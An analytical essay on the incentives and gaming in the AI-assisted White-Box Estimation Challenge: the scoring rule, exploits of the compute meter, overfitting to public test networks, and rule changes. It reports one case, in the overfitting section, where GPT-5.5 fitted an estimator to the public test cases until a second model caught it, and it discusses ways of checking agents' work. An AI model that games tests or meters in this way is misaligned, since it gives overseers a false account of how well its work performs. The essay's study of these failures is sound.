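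AIcrowd, a company that hosts AI contests, ran the challenge. Its *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists $50,000 in prizes for Phase 1 and $100,000 for Phase 2. Most of the money was for the best scores, but $30,000 was for the best ideas. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, up from eight layers in a warm-up round.

Nobody has a formula for the true average output, so the organisers run each network on a huge number of random inputs and use the average as ground truth. Entrants get a computing budget about 15,000 times smaller. One run of a Phase 1 network takes about 4.2 million arithmetic operations, so entrants can run it about 65,000 times, compared with about a billion runs for the ground truth.

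### Why extra sampling gains nothing

An entry's score on each network is

error × max(0.1, compute used ÷ budget)

where the error is the average squared difference from the reference, and lower scores are better. An entry that uses half its budget gets its error multiplied by 0.5. The multiplier cannot fall below 0.1, which stops entrants from winning with extremely cheap but inaccurate estimates. If an entry exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its answers with zeros.

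The obvious method is to run the network on as many random inputs as the budget allows and average the results. With n inputs, the error is V/n, where V measures how much the output varies from one input to the next. If each input costs c operations and the budget is B, the score above the floor is

(V/n) × (c × n/B) = V × c/B

The number of inputs cancels out. In the table, an error of 1 is what plain sampling achieves with the full budget.

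| Random inputs | Budget used | Error | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,250 | 5% | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 6,500 | 10% | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 32,500 | 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 65,000 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, an AI-assisted survey of entrants' published work, reports a test of this by the entrant trim_qewas. Runs with 65,000 and 6,500 inputs got the same score. Another entrant, omer_kiraz, spread the inputs out more evenly than chance would and found the best score at about 20,000 points. Doubling the number to 40,000 cut the error by 42% but made the score 15% worse. A user who only wanted the most accurate estimate would have preferred the version with the worse score.

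A team that relies on sampling can therefore improve its score only by getting more accuracy from each input or by reducing the number of operations counted per input. A mathematical idea that halves the error improves the score exactly as much as a fault in the counting method that halves that number. This gave entrants a strong reason to study how the organisers counted operations.

### Entries fitted to the public networks

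Some of the overfitting was accidental. During the warm-up round, the entrant violeta used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to improve an estimator and noticed that the score suddenly improved a lot. A second AI model checked the work and found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the estimator to the public test cases. The entrant then added rules and checks to prevent a repeat. Without the second model's check, an honest entrant could have submitted a useless method, believing it was a discovery.

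In Phase 1, the grader ran each entry on 50 public and 50 private networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner (2026) pointed out that a rival entry used exactly the same number of operations on every private network, but that the number varied across the public ones. The code may have recognised the public networks and treated them differently, but this was only a suspicion, and it is unclear whether the organisers ruled on it.

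The organisers replied that the leaderboard would not decide the prizes. Each team could choose up to two entries, which the organisers would rerun on new networks generated from secret seeds. They would use enough networks to separate entries with similar scores. Fitting an entry to the 50 public networks should therefore not help.

However, a worse score on the new networks would not prove that a team had cheated. According to the first version of *A technique census of Phase 1*, the entrant keenanpepper compared the 50 leaderboard networks with the full public collection. Only 0.19% of random samples had an average error as low as the leaderboard set's, so honest entries would probably also do worse on more typical networks.

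The organisers could give entrants detailed feedback because the final test used new networks. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) mentions a plan to show scores to more decimal places, the opposite of the ladder method. This was reasonable because new test items cost very little. Computing the reference for one Phase 1 network takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a modern graphics chip can do in minutes. In a contest on large language models with planted triggers, each new test model might cost $13,000, so the organisers would have more reason to limit feedback.

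### Computing that the meter missed

Fresh networks do not prevent gaming when the scoring software is flawed, because the flaw usually gives the same advantage on every network. The sponsor warned at the launch that its operation counter was "definitely hackable", for example by changing the counts held in memory. It made entrants responsible for ensuring that their code, or their AI assistant's code, did not hack the counter.

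A less obvious weakness was in the rules. In Phase 1, entrants could run code outside the meter, and the organisers charged for the time it took. AIcrowd's *scoring model* gives the formula

compute used = counted operations + 10¹¹ × seconds outside the meter

At that rate, 2.7 seconds would use up the whole Phase 1 budget. But if carefully written code could make the processor do 4 × 10¹¹ operations a second, only one operation in four would count against the budget. In *Recommendation*, a post on the contest forum, an entrant complained that the ranking of the top teams partly reflected this kind of engineering and the scheduling of the grading machine.

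The entrant mliston found a mistake in the meter. For one type of operation, the meter counted the multiplications but not the additions, which roughly halved the total for that operation. mliston's entry using this mistake scored 8.6 × 10⁻⁸, better than the 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ scored by an entry without it. mliston told the organisers about the mistake and did not choose the entry that used it for the final test.

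The two entries at the top of the Phase 1 leaderboard had even stranger scores. The first, at 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹, was almost 200 times better than the best entry that remained after the organisers' final rescoring. jamesrahenry, an entrant, writes that the two were "removed, not explained" by the organisers. This is not an official finding, so it is unclear whether the entries exploited the meter, memorised answers or did something else.

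During Phase 1, the organisers corrected the meter and added safeguards, which they announced in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026). They could have increased the penalty for time outside the meter, but this would have hurt the many entrants whose code spent that time on ordinary preparation. Mohanty (2026), in *Will the private re-evaluation verify instrumented share?*, said on the organisers' behalf that they would instead examine the code of any entry that might win a prize. The Alignment Research Center would make the final decision in each case.

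Mohanty also promised that finding or reporting a fault would not by itself disqualify anyone, though deliberately bypassing the meter could. The distinction was sensible, because punishing everyone whose entry had used a fault would have given mliston a reason to keep quiet.

### The wrong kind of method wins

The rules allowed any method, including sampling, and the sponsor said it ultimately wanted whichever worked best. But it strongly expected the best entries to avoid sampling. The leading warm-up entries had mostly done so, and the sponsor thought more advanced methods of the same kind would do well on the deeper Phase 1 networks. However, the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling, as AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) acknowledges.

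These entrants followed the rules and put their effort where the score rewarded it, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Sampling is good at estimating an average over ordinary inputs but bad at finding rare failures, so a team could win Phase 1 without helping to solve the problem that motivated the contest.

Phase 1 also used networks whose shape suited sampling fairly well. jamesrahenry compared a simple weight-based method with plain sampling on networks of different widths and depths, using the same amount of computing for both. Sampling did better on deeper networks, and the weight-based method did better on wider ones. The two did about equally well at the Phase 1 shape. Entrants could then try many ready-made improvements from years of research on better sampling.

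For Phase 2, the sponsor changed the shape specifically to make weight-based methods more competitive, and closed the gap in the meter.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 32 layers of 256 units | 16 layers of 1,024 units |
| Budget per network | 2.7 × 10¹¹ operations | 2.2 × 10¹² operations |
| Computing outside the meter | Allowed, with a charge for time | Banned, except up to 0.4 seconds for steering the program |
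| Submissions per team per day | 50 | 10 |
| Prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The new budget still allowed about 65,000 random inputs, because each one now took eight times as much compute. But the ranking of methods reversed. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo estimated in September that pure sampling would score about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on the new networks. 504aldo's own weight-based method scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, more than 200 times better, and still ranked only about tenth on the public leaderboard.

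Some of this looks like real progress. At the Phase 2 shape, the sponsor's published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo found approximations that kept most of the algorithm's accuracy while using a quarter of the budget, and published the code and 25 failed ideas. Other teams got similar accuracy using even less.

The Phase 2 result is weaker evidence that weight-based methods are better in general, since the sponsor had chosen a network shape that would favour them. Phase 1 remains the contest's best evidence about narrower, deeper networks. The sponsor's choice was partly justified because large language models are also much wider than they are deep. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so its proportions are closer to those of the Phase 2 networks. The difference between random and trained networks is larger, and neither phase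 tested whether the results carry over from one to the other.

### A prize for insight

The Alignment Research Center could not write a formula for the kind of progress it wanted, so it set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 to award at its own discretion. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) state that the money will go to the method that most improves the center's understanding of weight-based estimation. The center was less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and AI-written code that nobody could decipher. It planned to review about ten of the top entries, and perhaps more, for new ideas that had measurably improved the score.

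The budget limits computing only during the test, so entrants may do as much as they like beforehand and submit the results as data files. One entrant, keenanpepper, trained an estimator on 499,000 random networks. That entry scored poorly, but even a successful one might be hard to apply to a frontier model, because nobody can train hundreds of thousands of similar frontier models to learn from. The organisers allowed such training because they could not track it, but said that entries that relied on it were less likely to win the discretionary prize.

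The prize also gives teams a reason to explain their work. One entrant examined 1,405 graded Phase 1 submissions and found that 864 beat its own, nearly all without a published explanation. As jamesrahenry put it, "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". Score-prize winners had to release their code under an open-source licence, but code alone may not show why a method works.

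As a judge, the sponsor has to guard against entries written to please it. An AI assistant can easily produce a plausible but wrong explanation. Under the guidelines, entrants should disclose their use of AI and label unchecked explanations as guesswork, and 504aldo did both. The discretionary awards are a fifth of the prize money, so a team that cared only about income would still put the score first.

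The organisers originally planned to announce the results on 1 October 2026. In a September forum message, an entrant gave the date as 15 November. It is unclear who won either phase, or how much the private test changed the rankings.

### When AI agents do the work

The sponsor encouraged entrants to use AI, partly to learn how far AI could get on a research problem with a clear score. Many entrants left almost everything to it. One entrant, 504aldo, chose the directions and ran the experiments, but Anthropic's Claude wrote every line of the estimator. Another, andrei_bulzan, reported not having edited any code.

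AI also makes it easy to copy and adjust a method. After 504aldo published the code, another user noticed that 13 accounts had submitted it unchanged. The licence allowed this, and 504aldo was pleased. Another entrant changed one number in the code, which cut the cost by about 3.5% and moved the entry up fourteen places. A respectable mid-table rank is therefore poor evidence of new understanding, although none of this corrupts the measurements.

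Copied cheating would be more worrying. Rival teams usually see each other's scores but not their methods, so copying seems most likely within a team whose agents share notes and code, or when somebody posts a method on a forum. violeta's precaution of having a separate model check the work is a good one, but a checker that reads the other agents' notes may be persuaded by the same faulty reasoning. It would be safer to give the checker only the rules, the finished code, and test cases the other agents have never seen.

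Sponsors also have a reason to keep suspicious entries off the leaderboard. In Phase 2, AIcrowd ran automatic checks on every submission, followed by AI-assisted and human review where necessary, but an entry could appear on the leaderboard before its review was finished. An agent that sees an implausible score on the leaderboard might conclude that the organisers had accepted the method behind it. Hiding entries until their review is finished would prevent this, but honest teams would wait longer for their results.

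### What rule changes cost entrants

The Phase 2 rules made some careful work useless. A Phase 1 entry that relied on its own compiled code was no longer eligible, and its makers had to rewrite it using the operations in the official meter. Teams that had spent weeks on sampling also found that other methods worked better on the new networks.

Entrants consider the risk of rule changes when they decide whether to compete. If a team thinks there is a 30% chance that a rule change will ruin its work, a $50,000 prize is worth no more to it than a $35,000 prize with fixed rules. The sponsor would have to offer about $71,000 to restore the original incentive.

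The Alignment Research Center limited the harm from rule changes by making the largest ones between phases and giving each phase its own prizes. Mohanty promised not to apply the Phase 2 policy on unmetered computing to Phase 1, so people who had built good sampling methods could still win the prizes they had entered for. The Board of Longitude, by contrast, added conditions to the same reward after Harrison had passed its test.

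Changes within a phase were harder on entrants. The organisers updated the meter during Phase 1 and rescored existing entries while other teams were submitting better ones. The entrant konstantin_baltsat fell from 16th to 40th place over this period despite improving an entry by about 3% under the new meter. The Phase 2 submission deadline moved from 19 September to 17 October, which helped teams that needed more time but made the others wait longer for any prizes.

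Late in Phase 2, entrants reported more faults in the meter. The organisers planned to correct some of them, rescore the affected entries, and then let teams choose which entries to put forward, about a week before the deadline. AIcrowd had promised that once Phase 2 began, it would make only operational fixes that applied equally to all submissions. Correcting the meter arguably fits that promise, but a team that had spent a month designing its method around the old readings would have little time to adapt.

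Unclear rules can cause problems for teams even when the rules don't change. On 5 September, 504aldo asked whether teams could use Strassen's method, a well-known way to multiply matrices with fewer operations. The sponsor confirmed six days later that they could. Meanwhile, 504aldo kept ready an older entry that did not use the method and scored 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. Answering such questions quickly and publicly takes the sponsor little effort and saves every team from guessing.

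Leaving a known fault in place would also break a promise, because the sponsor told entrants that it would reward accurate estimation. Teams that declined to exploit the fault would lose to teams that did. A sponsor can at least say at the start which parts of the contest it may change, such as how much compute the meter counts for each operation, and which it will not, such as the prizes for a finished phase. It can also run an unpaid practice round long enough for entrants to find the worst faults. The White-Box Estimation Challenge had a three-week warm-up, but many of the faults were found only after there was prize money to win.
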